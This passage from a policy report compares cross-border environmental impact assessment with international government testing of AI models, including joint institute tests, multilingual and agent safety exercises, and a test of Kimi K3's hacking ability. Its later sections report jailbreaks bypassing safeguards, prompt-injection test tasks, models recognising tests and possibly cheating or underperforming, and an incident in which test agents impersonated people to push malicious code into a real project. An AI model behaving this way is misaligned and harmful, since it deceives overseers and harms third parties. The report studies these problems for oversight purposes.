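Craik (2008), in *EIAs and compliance*, distinguishes three accounts of how assessment affects decisions. The first treats planning as a technical exercise in which experts predict a project's effects and officials choose better because they know more. The second treats planning as political, so that publishing the findings and inviting comments gives interest groups a chance to press for what they want. The third also treats planning as political but expects the participants themselves to change. In *EIAs, interests and legitimacy* (2008), Craik looks for that change in institutions over many years, as officials who repeatedly have to consider harm abroad come to see preventing it as part of their job.

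The technical account has many critics. Ortolano and Shepherd (1995) accept that an assessment can force a "hard look" at a project and help the people it affects to coordinate. But they argue that an account based on information alone leaves out how agency power, corporate power and interest groups influence the decision.

Information alone may not change a decision. Suppose a factory will bring its owner 100, in any currency, and will probably cause 20 of damage to the owner's property and 150 of damage across the border. The owner gains 80 by building, while the two countries together lose 70. If an assessment reveals the foreign damage for the first time, the owner still gains 80. The assessment would change the owner's mind only if it showed that the owner's losses would exceed 100.

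Publicity could change the decision if it cost the owner something, for example because customers left or the neighbouring government retaliated against the owner's exports. Cancelling pays only if these reactions would cost more than 80. If the owner thinks there is a one in four chance of a reaction, the reaction would have to cost more than 320.

Changing the design takes much less pressure. Suppose a filter costs 30 and removes 60 per cent of the damage on both sides of the border. The owner would spend 30 to save 12, so would not fit it voluntarily. The filter becomes worthwhile if it also spares the owner more than 18 in bad publicity or retaliation.

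| Plan | Owner's gain, before any publicity cost | Damage abroad | Both countries together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build as planned | 80 | 150 | −70 |
| Build with the filter | 62 | 60 | 2 |
| Do not build | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the filter cost only 10, the owner would fit it as soon as they learned of it from the assessment. We should therefore expect assessments to produce many cheap improvements, some expensive ones and few cancellations. If norms changed so that owners cared more about foreigners, the design would also improve long before the factory was cancelled. An owner would fit even a filter costing 30 once they gave foreigners' losses more than a fifth of the weight they gave their own, but would cancel the factory only once they gave foreigners' losses slightly more weight than their own.

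The information account is more convincing when the affected state has information the owner needs. Criddle and Fox-Decent (2026) make this point in *Pollution* about the Trail smelter, whose fumes damaged farms in Washington State. Canada wanted to keep the smelter running without causing serious harm, but it could not work out how far to cut the fumes without data on the land and crops on the American side.

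They also describe a warning based on a bad prediction. Before its hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll in 1954, the United States told foreign governments to keep ships out of a danger area of 50,000 square miles. The explosion was more than twice as powerful as scientists had predicted, and the wind changed. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat outside the area, and one of its crew died six months later.

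### Equal treatment for foreigners

Knox (2002), in *The myth and reality of transboundary environmental impact assessment*, argues that governments used regional assessment agreements mainly to prevent discrimination, a more modest aim than preventing cross-border harm. Most of the countries that negotiated the agreements already had assessment laws at home. The agreements mainly added that a government must consider effects abroad just as it does effects at home, and must let foreign residents take part on the same terms as its own. Knox calls the usual account, that states assess projects to comply with an international ban on cross-border harm, a myth because the agreements cover only some activities and contain no firm ban on the harm an assessment finds.

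Knox cites a compendium of African laws in which only four of twenty countries with assessment rules had provisions on effects abroad. The European Community had a directive on the subject from 1985, but by July 1991 only five member states had made formal arrangements to consult each other. American courts disagreed about whether the US statute applied overseas. In 1993, one court held that it covered a government agency's activities in Antarctica, while another held that it did not cover American military bases in Japan.

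In the factory example, equal treatment would mean that the owner's government considered the 150 of damage abroad as if it fell on its own citizens. A government that would never allow such damage at home would find it hard to approve the factory, but one that regularly allows it could approve the factory without discriminating. An AI agreement based on equal treatment would be limited in the same way. If a country does not require developers to assess frontier models for risks to its own people, equal treatment would not require them to assess risks to foreigners. Craik likewise concludes that extending domestic assessment across borders will not be adequate without further cooperation between states.

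A dispute over a waste site in Texas shows that foreign pressure can build even without such an agreement. In the 1990s, a proposal to put low-level radioactive waste at Sierra Blanca, near the Mexican border, angered political parties across Mexico's political spectrum. Mexican officials complained that their country had no effective say in projects run by American states. Texas's environmental agency refused the permit in October 1998, though Knox's account does not establish how much the Mexican protests contributed. The agency could refuse because the site needed a permit, so the case involved more than a procedural duty.

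When the United States, Canada and Mexico were negotiating an assessment agreement, Mexico insisted that the agreement cover projects approved by the border states, while the heads of nine American state environmental agencies wanted it limited to federal activities. The same question could arise over AI in any federal country where states or provinces regulate developers.

### The American statute

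The US National Environmental Policy Act, signed in January 1970, requires federal agencies to write a detailed statement before any major action that would significantly affect the environment. Agencies seldom write one. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, cited an official estimate that fewer than 1 per cent of reviews were detailed statements. About 95 per cent of projects fell into categories that agencies had already exempted from detailed study.

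An environmental assessment is a shorter study meant to establish whether a project needs a full impact statement. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Bringing NEPA Back to Basics* (2023) puts the number of substantive reviews at about 12,000 a year and attributes it to the government's own regulations, which required an assessment before an agency could find that a project had no significant impact. Assessments have also grown longer. A federal court described them in 1991 as miniature impact statements, and many now run to hundreds of pages.

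An agency can avoid the full statement by changing the project enough to find that the remaining harm is not significant. It might move a planned road away from a wetland and promise to restore the land it disturbs. *Let's Bring a Bit of Substance to NEPA* calls this a "somewhat backhanded" way of encouraging agencies to reduce harm, because the statute does not require them to carry out the measures they study. California's equivalent law imposes a substantive duty on public agencies to reduce or avoid significant effects whenever feasible.

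Agencies have good reason to avoid a full environmental impact statement. Karkkainen explains in *Toward a smarter NEPA* that predictions are always inexact, so an opponent can always find something to challenge. To protect themselves in court, agencies often write documents that are long, expensive and uninformative. As early as 1978, the White House's environmental council complained that the statement had become "an end in itself", according to *Will NEPA Reform Actually Work This Time* (2026).

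The wasted money and time may be part of why the law works. If a full statement would cost the factory owner more than 18 in fees and delay, the owner would fit the filter to avoid it, whether or not anyone abroad complained. A quick, cheap assessment would remove that incentive. Reformers who want a light procedure for AI would therefore need another incentive for developers to make their models safer, such as publicity. They would also need somebody to check afterwards that the developer had kept its promises, since promising an improvement lets the project skip the longer study.

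American courts can halt a project until the agency completes the assessment procedure, a power that Knox says most other countries have been reluctant to give their judges. But American courts cannot reject a project because of the harm it will do. The Supreme Court held in 1989, in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council*, that an agency that has properly identified the harm may still decide that "other values outweigh the environmental costs".

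In May 2025 the Supreme Court went further in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin, after a review of more than 3,600 pages. An appeals court cancelled the approval because the board had not looked closely enough at the extra drilling and refining the railway would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed without dissent. The majority called the statute purely procedural, told judges to defer to agencies on how much detail a review needs, and held that the board did not have to study drilling and refining projects separate from the railway. It added that a flaw in a review is not by itself a reason to cancel the approval.

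The ruling could make agencies less afraid of the courts, which could shorten reviews but also weaken agencies' incentive to improve a project to avoid a full statement. Its treatment of separate projects also matters to anyone copying the statute for AI. Much of the harm from a model comes from what other people do with it, but a developer under a similar rule might argue that it only had to study the model itself.

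### What officials and developers report

The best evidence on ordinary projects is *The interminable issue of effectiveness* (Cashmore, Gwilliam and colleagues, 2004), which collected the available studies of what assessments had achieved. Most of these studies were European, and their questions were framed in different ways.

Researchers studied 40 British planning decisions by reading the documents and interviewing planners, developers and consultants. Planning officers said the environmental assessment had a substantial or considerable influence on their recommendation in 35 per cent of cases. When asked what would have happened without it, they thought the decision would have been reversed in only one case. In 47 per cent of cases, they thought the assessment had made no difference. In the rest, they mentioned other benefits, such as information that helped them set conditions on the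 permit.

Changes to the design were much more common. About two-thirds of the projects in that study changed before or after the developer submitted its report, and other British studies found changes in about half or more. A Dutch study based on more than 600 telephone responses about 100 projects found an effect on the design in 52 per cent. Many of the changes were small. Cashmore and colleagues describe the usual result as "fine tuning" and small reductions in harm, with little effect on basic choices such as where to build.

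This is roughly the pattern to expect from the factory example, but it does not prove the same incentives were at work. Developers may have changed some designs for reasons unrelated to the assessment, and the studies seldom separate those changes from the ones the assessment caused.

The largest international survey, published in 1996, drew 324 responses from practitioners and officials. Of these, 69 per cent thought assessment was very or moderately influential in decisions, and 72 per cent thought the same of its influence on permit conditions. Only 18 per cent said that it always or often avoided irreversible changes, and 29 per cent said that it seldom or never did. This is a concern for AI because the release of open weights is also irreversible. Permit conditions, where respondents thought assessment did well, work best when somebody can still enforce them after the project starts.

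All these figures depend on people's opinions of work that many of them did for a living. In a Dutch government study of ten assessments, researchers judged two effective from the documents alone, four after reconstructing the cases in more detail, and six when they relied on participants' opinions. In the British study of 40 decisions, officers who said the assessment had mattered often left no sign of this in their written reports. Practitioners conclude that assessment is largely positive but needs more resources, which one critic quoted by Cashmore and colleagues says is what an emerging profession would be expected to state.

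A later review of 64 studies from a 20-year period, *Evaluating EIA systems' effectiveness*, found that researchers still relied heavily on surveys and interviews to measure effects on outcomes. It identified the lack of methods for measuring the direct effect on decisions as one of the field's serious gaps.

Cashmore and colleagues suspect that assessments have little influence on decisions mainly because developers produce them as separate reports while the engineers carry on designing. In half the cases in one British study, the design changed after the report came out, so some of the report's proposed safeguards may no longer have fitted the project. An AI developer that keeps adjusting a model after its evaluation would have the same problem much sooner.

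Some evidence also supports the idea that assessment slowly changes the people who do it. In the Dutch study of 100 projects, 65 per cent showed an indirect effect, defined as an effect on something other than the decision at hand, such as an organisation's skills or values. Cashmore and colleagues hypothesise that gradual change inside bureaucracies and companies may be worth more than the effects on individual decisions. The Dutch researchers also asked whether the benefits to decision-making justified the time and cost. They found no net benefit for 30 per cent of the projects and a large benefit for 14 per cent.

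### A comparison among Indian mines

One of the few studies with a comparison group comes from India, where large projects need an environmental clearance before construction. The clearance is a licence, and the assessment is part of the process for obtaining it. Until 2006, public hearings on the assessment were required only for mines larger than 25 hectares. A reform that year extended the requirement to smaller mines and changed several other rules for mines of all sizes.

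Pande and Sudarshan (2019), in *Harnessing transparency initiatives to improve India's environmental clearance process*, compared how mines above and below the old 25-hectare cutoff changed after the reform to isolate the effect of the hearings. Only the smaller mines faced a new hearing requirement, so a change seen only among them would probably be due to the hearings. The researchers matched the mines' applications with satellite images and pollution data, and measured conditions from two years before clearance to two years after.

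The study found no significant effect of the hearings on costs, deforestation or pollution. After the reform, mines were 19 percentage points more likely to clear forest illegally before they had permission. But this increase occurred on both sides of the cutoff, so the hearings do not explain it.

The study could have missed a real effect because the sample was small and some water monitors were far from the mines. Pande and Sudarshan also had no data on benefits such as local jobs. Anecdotal evidence suggests that mines often failed to publish the draft assessment 30 days before the hearing, as the rules require. If so, the study tested hearings at which many people had not seen the findings, and it provides little evidence about a well-run procedure. It is still a reason not to assume that requiring consultation will improve results.

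The reform had a clearer effect on the size of mines, but the way companies responded made forest loss worse. Balietti, Page and colleagues (2018), in *Lease Splitting and Dirty Entrants*, studied Indian mining leases from 2000 to 2013. After the reform, the average mine became smaller, and an unusual number of mines were just under 5 hectares, which exempted them from the strict requirements. Districts with a larger share of these small mines lost more forest per hectare leased.

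Some companies avoid environmental assessment by dividing one large project into several small ones. Enríquez de Salamanca (2016), in *Project splitting in environmental impact assessment*, looked mainly at Spain and concluded that this is much more common than people generally accept. A duty that applies to AI models above a fixed amount of training compute would similarly tempt developers to stop training just below the threshold, or to divide the work between models that each fall under it.

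### Loans from the World Bank

A lender can respond to a bad assessment by withholding its money, which a neighbouring country usually cannot do. In 1989 the World Bank decided that the projects it supervises in borrowing countries should have an environmental assessment, which it generally leaves to the borrower to carry out. Knox notes that this encouraged developing countries to set up their own procedures, which is some evidence that an outside requirement can change institutions. But in practice, many of the poorest countries assessed projects only when a donor made it a condition of aid.

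Two dams lost World Bank support after the Bank's compliance with its own rules became a public issue. In 1992 an independent review commissioned by the Bank found that neither the Bank nor India had properly assessed how the Sardar Sarovar dam would affect the environment and the people it would displace. India gave up the rest of the Bank's loan in 1993 and finished the dam without it. In Nepal, opponents of the planned Arun III dam brought the first case before the Bank's Inspection Panel, which hears complaints that the Bank has broken its own policies. The Bank withdrew in 1995 and Nepal dropped the plan. In 2018 an Indian state company began building a larger power project on the same river.

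Losing the loan stopped one dam, at least for two decades, because it had no other source of money. The other dam went ahead because its government could pay for it. The nearest comparison in AI would be an investor or cloud provider that insisted on an assessment before supplying money or computing power. This would put little pressure on a developer that could easily find another supplier. Both dams are famous because the Bank pulled out, so they don't show how often an assessment changes an ordinary loan.

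### Three disputes under the Espoo Convention

The closest parallels to the duty some people want for AI are cases in which one country accuses another of skipping the Espoo procedure. Three of the best-known cases concern nuclear power stations and a canal.

Belarus built a nuclear power station at Ostrovets, about 50 kilometres from Vilnius, the capital of Lithuania. Lithuania complained in 2011 that Belarus had not consulted it properly. In 2014 the convention's members found that Belarus had failed to carry out several steps of the procedure correctly, and in 2019 they found that it had not adequately justified choosing Ostrovets over other sites. By then the reactors were well advanced, and the first began supplying electricity at Ostrovets in November 2020. Belarus went ahead despite bad publicity and a retaliatory Lithuanian law to keep the station's electricity off Lithuania's market,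 so, in the terms of the factory example, these consequences mattered less to Belarus than having the power station.

The dispute over the Bystroe canal produced the first inquiry commission under the convention. In 2004 Ukraine began dredging a shipping route through its part of the Danube delta, a wetland it shares with Romania. Romania asked for an inquiry that August, and in July 2006 the commission concluded unanimously that the canal was likely to cause significant harm across the border. The process took far longer than the convention allows. In 2008 the convention's members found that Ukraine had breached it and issued a caution. Ukraine kept the canal open, and the two governments were still arguing about dredging there in 2023.

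Britain gave consent for the Hinkley Point C nuclear power station in March 2013 without notifying other countries, because it considered significant effects abroad unlikely. An Taisce, an Irish conservation charity, challenged the decision in the English courts and lost its appeal in 2014. The convention's compliance committee found in 2016 that Britain should have notified its neighbours, since it could not rule out a serious accident with effects abroad, but construction continued. The disagreement was over the meaning of "likely", and a government hosting an AI developer could say in equally good faith that a catastrophe abroad was improbable and that it did not need to notify anyone.

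In all three cases the finding of a breach came after the government had committed to the project, and the project continued, much as the pulp mill in Uruguay did. These are also cases in which cooperation failed. A government that receives a notice, asks for a taller chimney and gets one has no reason to complain, so a list of disputes leaves out the procedure's successes. These cases still show that a state determined to build can do so despite an adverse finding, even when a neighbouring state is affected and protests for years.

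### Projects that nobody proposed

Assessment might have its greatest effect on plans that companies drop before anyone outside hears of them. Cashmore and colleagues cite evidence that a good system deters developers from proposing environmentally unsound projects, but say this would be extremely difficult to measure. A paper published by JICA, Japan's development aid agency, describes the main benefit of the American statute as the many bad projects that were never proposed or that stalled, and says that engineers in particular began to think differently about planning. This may well be true, but researchers have no records from which to count projects that were never proposed.

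India's 2006 reform provides rare evidence of such projects. It moved many clearance decisions from the central government to the states, some of which enforced environmental rules much more strictly than others. Lovo (2014) used this difference to study how many polluting firms started up. In the accepted version, Lovo reports that the number of new polluting firms fell by close to 12 per cent after the reform, mainly in states with stricter enforcement. Industries not covered by the reform showed no such effect, which makes a general economic slowdown a less likely explanation.

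Some of the missing firms may have opened in a more lenient state, or stayed small and unregistered, outside the clearance rules. Others may have given up because Indian officials can refuse clearance. An AI developer that only has to assess, notify and listen does not face that risk, so such a duty would probably deter fewer projects than India's rules did.

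## Joint government testing of AI models

Unlike researchers who study environmental assessments, AI testers can repeat the same test on the same model many times and change one condition at a time. Several governments have done this together since 2024. Their results are good evidence of how far one country can rely on a test conducted in another, and of what particular models could do under particular conditions, but they do not show how a developer or a foreign government will respond to them.

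### Two American models in 2024

In April 2024 the AI safety institutes of Britain and the United States (UK AISI and US AISI) agreed to test advanced models together and share access to them, according to UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*. They began with an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* covers four domains: biology, hacking, software and AI development, and how well the safeguards held. Anthropic gave the institutes access for what they called a "limited period" and received their findings before the release. The findings became public on 19 November, four weeks after the release.

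Each institute ran its own tests, and the two then worked together on methods and interpretation. US AISI used 40 public hacking challenges. The new model solved 32.5 per cent of them, and the best older model 35 per cent. UK AISI used 47 challenges, 32 of which were private. On those it rated at "cybersecurity apprentice" level, the new model solved 36 per cent and the best older one 29 per cent. A government that saw only one institute's results would have thought the new model slightly weaker at hacking than its rivals or stronger, depending on which results it saw. The institutes warned that small differences like these might fall within the margin of error.

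Both institutes found that the safeguards could be bypassed. US AISI tried publicly known jailbreaks, which are inputs written to make a model answer requests it should refuse, and most of them worked. UK AISI also used jailbreaks of its own and routinely got past the safeguards.

UK AISI withheld its biology results, so the published biology findings all come from US AISI. On multiple-choice questions about practical research, the model mostly scored well below human experts. When US AISI gave it bioinformatics software, its scores rose, sometimes above the experts' scores. Testing the model without the software would not have revealed this, although a real user could easily supply such software.

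The second joint test covered OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December 2024. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) examined three domains, leaving out safeguards, and again gave the developer their initial findings before the release. The version they tested lacked some of the protections planned for the public one, and it had trouble using tools and formatting its output. Staff adjusted their software, ran all the tests, found more faults and ran the tests again. UK AISI announced the results on 18 December.

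On the 40 public hacking challenges, o1 succeeded in 35 per cent of its attempts. Given ten attempts at each challenge, it solved 45 per cent of them at least once. The higher figure should be used for an attacker who can easily try again. A foreign official who received either figure without the method would not know whether it was the success rate per attempt or the share of challenges solved within ten attempts.

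In their full report on Claude, US AISI and UK AISI warned against treating the results as a sign that the model was safe or fit for release. Users with more time would probably find better techniques, and the institutes had spent far less on each task than a human expert would cost.

### Three institutes, one model, different scores

In November 2024 Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (the Network). For its first meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from the US company Meta. The Network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* explains that the institutes deliberately used well-known benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) that were probably too easy for the model. They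 wanted to find out whether three governments would get the same result.

US AISI, UK AISI and Singapore at first got different scores for the same model on a benchmark of school mathematics problems, although all three gave it eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. US AISI recorded 96.4 per cent correct answers, UK AISI 94.8 per cent and Singapore 89.9 per cent. The teams exchanged their code and the model's full outputs, read through them together, and found that their programs extracted the final answer differently and set different limits on how much the model could write. After the teams fixed these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2 per cent.

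The model's error rate implied by Singapore's figure fell from one problem in ten to about one in 26 after the correction, with no change to the model or the problems.

A reading test produced a wider gap in results, this time without a mistake by any of the testers. The benchmark includes questions that the text does not answer, to check whether the model makes up an answer. US AISI had the model reason step by step and spent time refining detailed instructions, while the other two gave it basic instructions.

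| Institute | School mathematics, per cent correct | Reading test, score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2 (89.9 before correction) | 77.5 |
| UK AISI | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| US AISI | 96.4 | 82.7 |

### What the pilot means for a state that relies on another's test

Faults like Singapore's are more worrying in a test for a dangerous ability. If the testing software cuts a model off before it finishes planning an attack, the tester records a failure and the model looks safer than it is. An affected state should therefore check low scores at least as carefully as high ones.

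The fault was discovered only because two other institutes had run the same benchmark on the same model and could read Singapore's code. A government that had received only the figure of 89.9 would have had no reason to doubt it. This case supports the rule in the International Law Commission's 2001 articles that the state of origin must send the data and analysis behind its assessment, and the Espoo Convention's requirement to disclose methods. For AI, the equivalent would be the test code, the settings and the full record of what the model wrote.

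Even those may not be enough for an unreleased model. Anyone can download Llama and repeat the test, but before release the developer decides who gets access. The affected state then has to negotiate its own access or trust someone else's record.

The reading test matters for any treaty that uses test results as a threshold. If a score of 80 triggered a full assessment, only the American method would trigger it. A state of origin that wanted to avoid the assessment could choose basic instructions and honestly report 77.5. The treaty would therefore have to specify the method as well as the score. One way to do this, which the Network discussed, is to have testers register their methods before they start.

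### Ten languages

The second exercise, in February 2025, tested whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes its main part. The institutes translated several hundred prompts into nine languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili, Japanese and Telugu. The prompts dealt with violent and non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Singapore ran them on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Another model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and people who knew the language checked its judgments.

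The human markers judged an average of 85.1 per cent of one model's answers acceptable, and 73.7 per cent of the other's. The institutes did not say which model got which score. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model handled only about half of the jailbreak prompts acceptably. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in their best other language.

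The automated judge's ratings differed from people's on 18.9 per cent of the Japanese answers and 15 per cent of the Telugu ones. The most common disagreement was over answers that began with a warning but then gave harmful information, which the automated judge rated as safe. A government that relied on automated ratings in a language its testers could not read would overestimate how well the safeguards worked.

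Local law also affected the results. Canada's team, which marked the Cantonese answers for Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, found that some prompts no longer tested anything. One concerned copyright in T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*, which expired in Canada in 2016. The developer's home government is unlikely to notice problems like this, which is a reason to involve affected states in designing the test.

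These results are indicative at best because they come from a single run per language, most languages had few markers, and some were tested on only part of the prompts.

### Agents

In July 2025 the Network published its third exercise, on agents. The United States did not take part. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes two strands. Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and UK AISI led the one on hacking.

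For the first strand, the institutes assembled about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of task. In some, the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport, and the agent passed if it refused. In others, the request was innocent but a file contained a hidden instruction, such as to send the user's money to a stranger, which the agent had to ignore. The rest contained a risk the user had overlooked. For example, an agent asked to post a list of tweets might find a password in one of them, and should leave it out.

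The agents did badly, passing about 40 per cent of the tasks in English. The better of the two models reached about 57 per cent in its best language, and the other about 35 per cent. In the earlier exercise, where models only answered questions, the best results were close to 99 per cent. This suggests that a model that behaves well in conversation may be less safe once it can act, but the two exercises used different models and tasks, so the size of the drop means little.

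Two automated judges disagreed with people on about 23 and 28 per cent of the tasks, and in most languages they were too lenient.

In the hacking strand, the British and Australian institutes and the EU's AI Office ran two open models on public challenges and varied the settings. Doubling the amount of text a model could process per attempt added almost no successes. Making the output more random reduced one model's accuracy but hardly affected the other's. The models also ran into faults in the test computers on 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed. The tasks were still solvable, but the institutes thought the faults might have lowered the scores.

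### Who can check the result

A country that takes part in a joint test may not be able to repeat it. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) recorded what each member did in the three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. Australia ran its own tests in the second and third exercises, and France, South Korea and the EU did so in the third. Adan and colleagues found no record that Canada or Kenya had run a model in any of the exercises.

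Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the third exercise. Singapore ran them and scored them with its own tools. The automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so the Kenyan team was well placed to notice the judges' mistakes but had little control over the judges. Canada had a similar role, which suggests that national wealth does not fully explain how the work was divided. Adan and colleagues caution that the reports may omit some work, and that Canada and Kenya may have preferred these roles.

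Under a cross-border duty, a state can therefore improve an assessment by contributing what it knows and still have to take the result on trust. As one remedy, Adan and colleagues recommend giving every participant direct access to the model and letting each lead part of the work. Governments with few testers of their own could also follow the example of Australia, which drew on universities, research institutes and private security companies, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

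### A new name and a first set of guidance

Adan and colleagues found no further joint exercise published by the Network by October 2026. In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the Network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a renewed focus on the science of testing, with Britain as coordinator.

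The US member is now CAISI, the successor to US AISI and the government's AI testing centre at the standards agency NIST. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists CAISI's aims in the Network as promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering "authoritarian influence". An organisation with those aims could hardly serve as a neutral place for the United States and China to exchange assessments.

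The members did agree on principles that such an exchange would need. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight, including that testers should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, and that non-specialists should be able to understand the main findings. The members left open what testers should keep secret. Canada's institute later proposed publishing as much as possible but withholding material such as test questions about chemical weapons and details of successful jailbreaks, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

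The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, when members met in Seoul in July 2026. Much of it deals with problems that the pilot exposed. It advises testers to score every model by the same rules, start with small runs to catch faults, and keep complete logs along with the exact version of the model and its settings. It also advises them to set aside perhaps 20 to 30 per cent of the questions for the final score, so that they do not report results on the same questions they used to refine their instructions.

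The guidance covers only existing tests that are scored automatically, mainly tests of capability. It leaves out tests of safeguards, most of the problems specific to testing agents, studies of how much a model helps a person compared with ordinary tools, and the interpretation of results. A government that wanted to know whether a foreign model endangered its hospitals would need nearly all of these. The Network plans to cover agents next. The guidance does not require members to test models or to share their findings with each other.

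### The test of Kimi K3

China is not a member of the Network, but its developers publish some of the strongest open-weight models. On 16 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 and said it would release the weights by 27 July. On 23 July the British and American governments published a joint assessment of the model's hacking ability, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

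One part of the testing used 41 known flaws in the software that runs programs inside Google's Chrome browser. The model had to turn each flaw into a working attack, and scored points for the stages it reached. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at hacking as of June. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, where an attacker can run any program on the target. The leading American models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

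In the other part, the models attacked a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the leading American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models did so in six and seven. These rates are imprecise because ten attempts is a small sample; one success in ten is compatible with a true rate from below 1 per cent to about 45 per cent.

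UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended networks on its own once someone had given it access and directed it to attack. Real networks may be harder to attack than the simulated network used in the test, which had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so readers cannot use the scores to compare what an ordinary customer could do with each model.

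Kimi K3 was developed in China, and two of the other states it might affect assessed it themselves. CAISI had tested an earlier Moonshot model, but only after that model's release in November 2025. This time the governments could test before the weights were released, because Moonshot first offered the model as a service. They had 11 days and used seven. How Moonshot hosted the model also limited which tests they could run. UK AISI planned to test Kimi K3 more fully once the weights were public, when the results could no longer influence the release.

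Any government with poorly defended networks could learn from the published test that a capable open model was probably four days away, which left little time to find and fix weak points. UK AISI and CAISI described no consultation with Moonshot or the Chinese government, and nobody had a duty to respond to their findings. Moonshot later released the weights, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

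Affected states can therefore do part of an assessment without the state of origin's cooperation if they have expert testers and the developer sells access first. Australia could not have tested the OpenAI agents that reached Medicare this way, because they were running inside the company.

### Models that recognise a test

A test predicts how a model will behave in use only if the model behaves the same way during the test. Some models now show signs of detecting when they are being tested. To test whether GPT-6 Astra would cheat, OpenAI hid a shortcut in the software around a set of very hard hacking problems. Astra never tried to use the shortcut, while another OpenAI model, Sol, tried most of the time. But the LessWrong post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* points out that in at least half of the runs, Astra reasoned about how it would be graded. It may have avoided the shortcut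 because it identified the shortcut as a possible test.

OpenAI accepts part of this criticism. On 9 September it revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to add that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable, and that readers should consider that absence alongside the evidence of test recognition.

Testers can check a model's written reasoning for signs that it recognises a test. However, the Network's guidance warns that a model may recognise a test without writing about it, and that measuring this is still a research problem. Hiding the test is also difficult. In April 2026, UK AISI reported that an agent inside one of its closed test environments had worked out the institute's name and identified a member of staff.

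When a model recognises that it is being tested, the effect depends on the kind of test. Results from a test of safeguards or conduct will be too favourable if the model behaves better when it suspects it is being tested. In a capability test, a model might do badly on purpose, which would hide a danger. It might also cheat, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. In July 2026, UK AISI announced that it had found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations.

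Adding a second government does not solve this. The pilot exposed Singapore's fault because the other institutes did not share it. If a model recognises the same benchmark in London, Washington and Singapore, all three institutes will get the same misleading score, and their agreement will make the score more convincing.

### Tests that reach other countries

More realistic tests should be harder for models to recognise as tests, but they can also be dangerous. The agents in the Network's 2025 exercise used simulated tools, so they sent no real money or emails. Seah and colleagues accepted some loss of realism to avoid real-world effects.

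UK AISI made the opposite choice in an exercise the following summer, described in its *Incident Report* (2026). It gave seven models hacking challenges on simulated networks, with access to the open internet and with the developers' misuse filters switched off. The 19 unsanctioned actions that Schwab and colleagues cite came from 10 of 122 runs, and the agents aimed them at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to win approval. A volunteer maintainer rejected the code.

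The institute has found no resulting harm. It stopped the tests within an hour of noticing unusual traffic on 28 July, but the activity had begun on 25 July. Nobody had been monitoring the runs live. Some of the instructions contained errors that led the agents to believe the challenge had no legitimate solution, though agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. According to Out-Law, a legal news service, nobody had told the agents what they must not do on the internet. UK AISI could not establish whether the agents knew their targets were real or thought they were part of the exercise.

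The institute notified GitHub, the American platform that hosted the software project, before publishing the report. It also contacted others who were affected, and promised to limit internet access more tightly and monitor future tests live.

Legally, Britain was the state of origin for this activity, even though American companies had built the models. The people the agents approached could have been anywhere. A duty to assess internal testing for harm abroad would therefore have to cover government testers as well as developers, even when governments run the tests to protect themselves from foreign models.

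## How governments share or withhold models, results and warnings

UK AISI could run its July exercise because Anthropic and OpenAI had given it their models. Two months later, the White House intervened. The dispute that followed, and the talks between Washington and Beijing in the same weeks, show what governments do with models and warnings when no treaty specifies what they must share. Governments' actions are better evidence than their speeches, but unnamed officials often give the reasons for those actions, and private refusals leave no record.

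### The White House and the British testers

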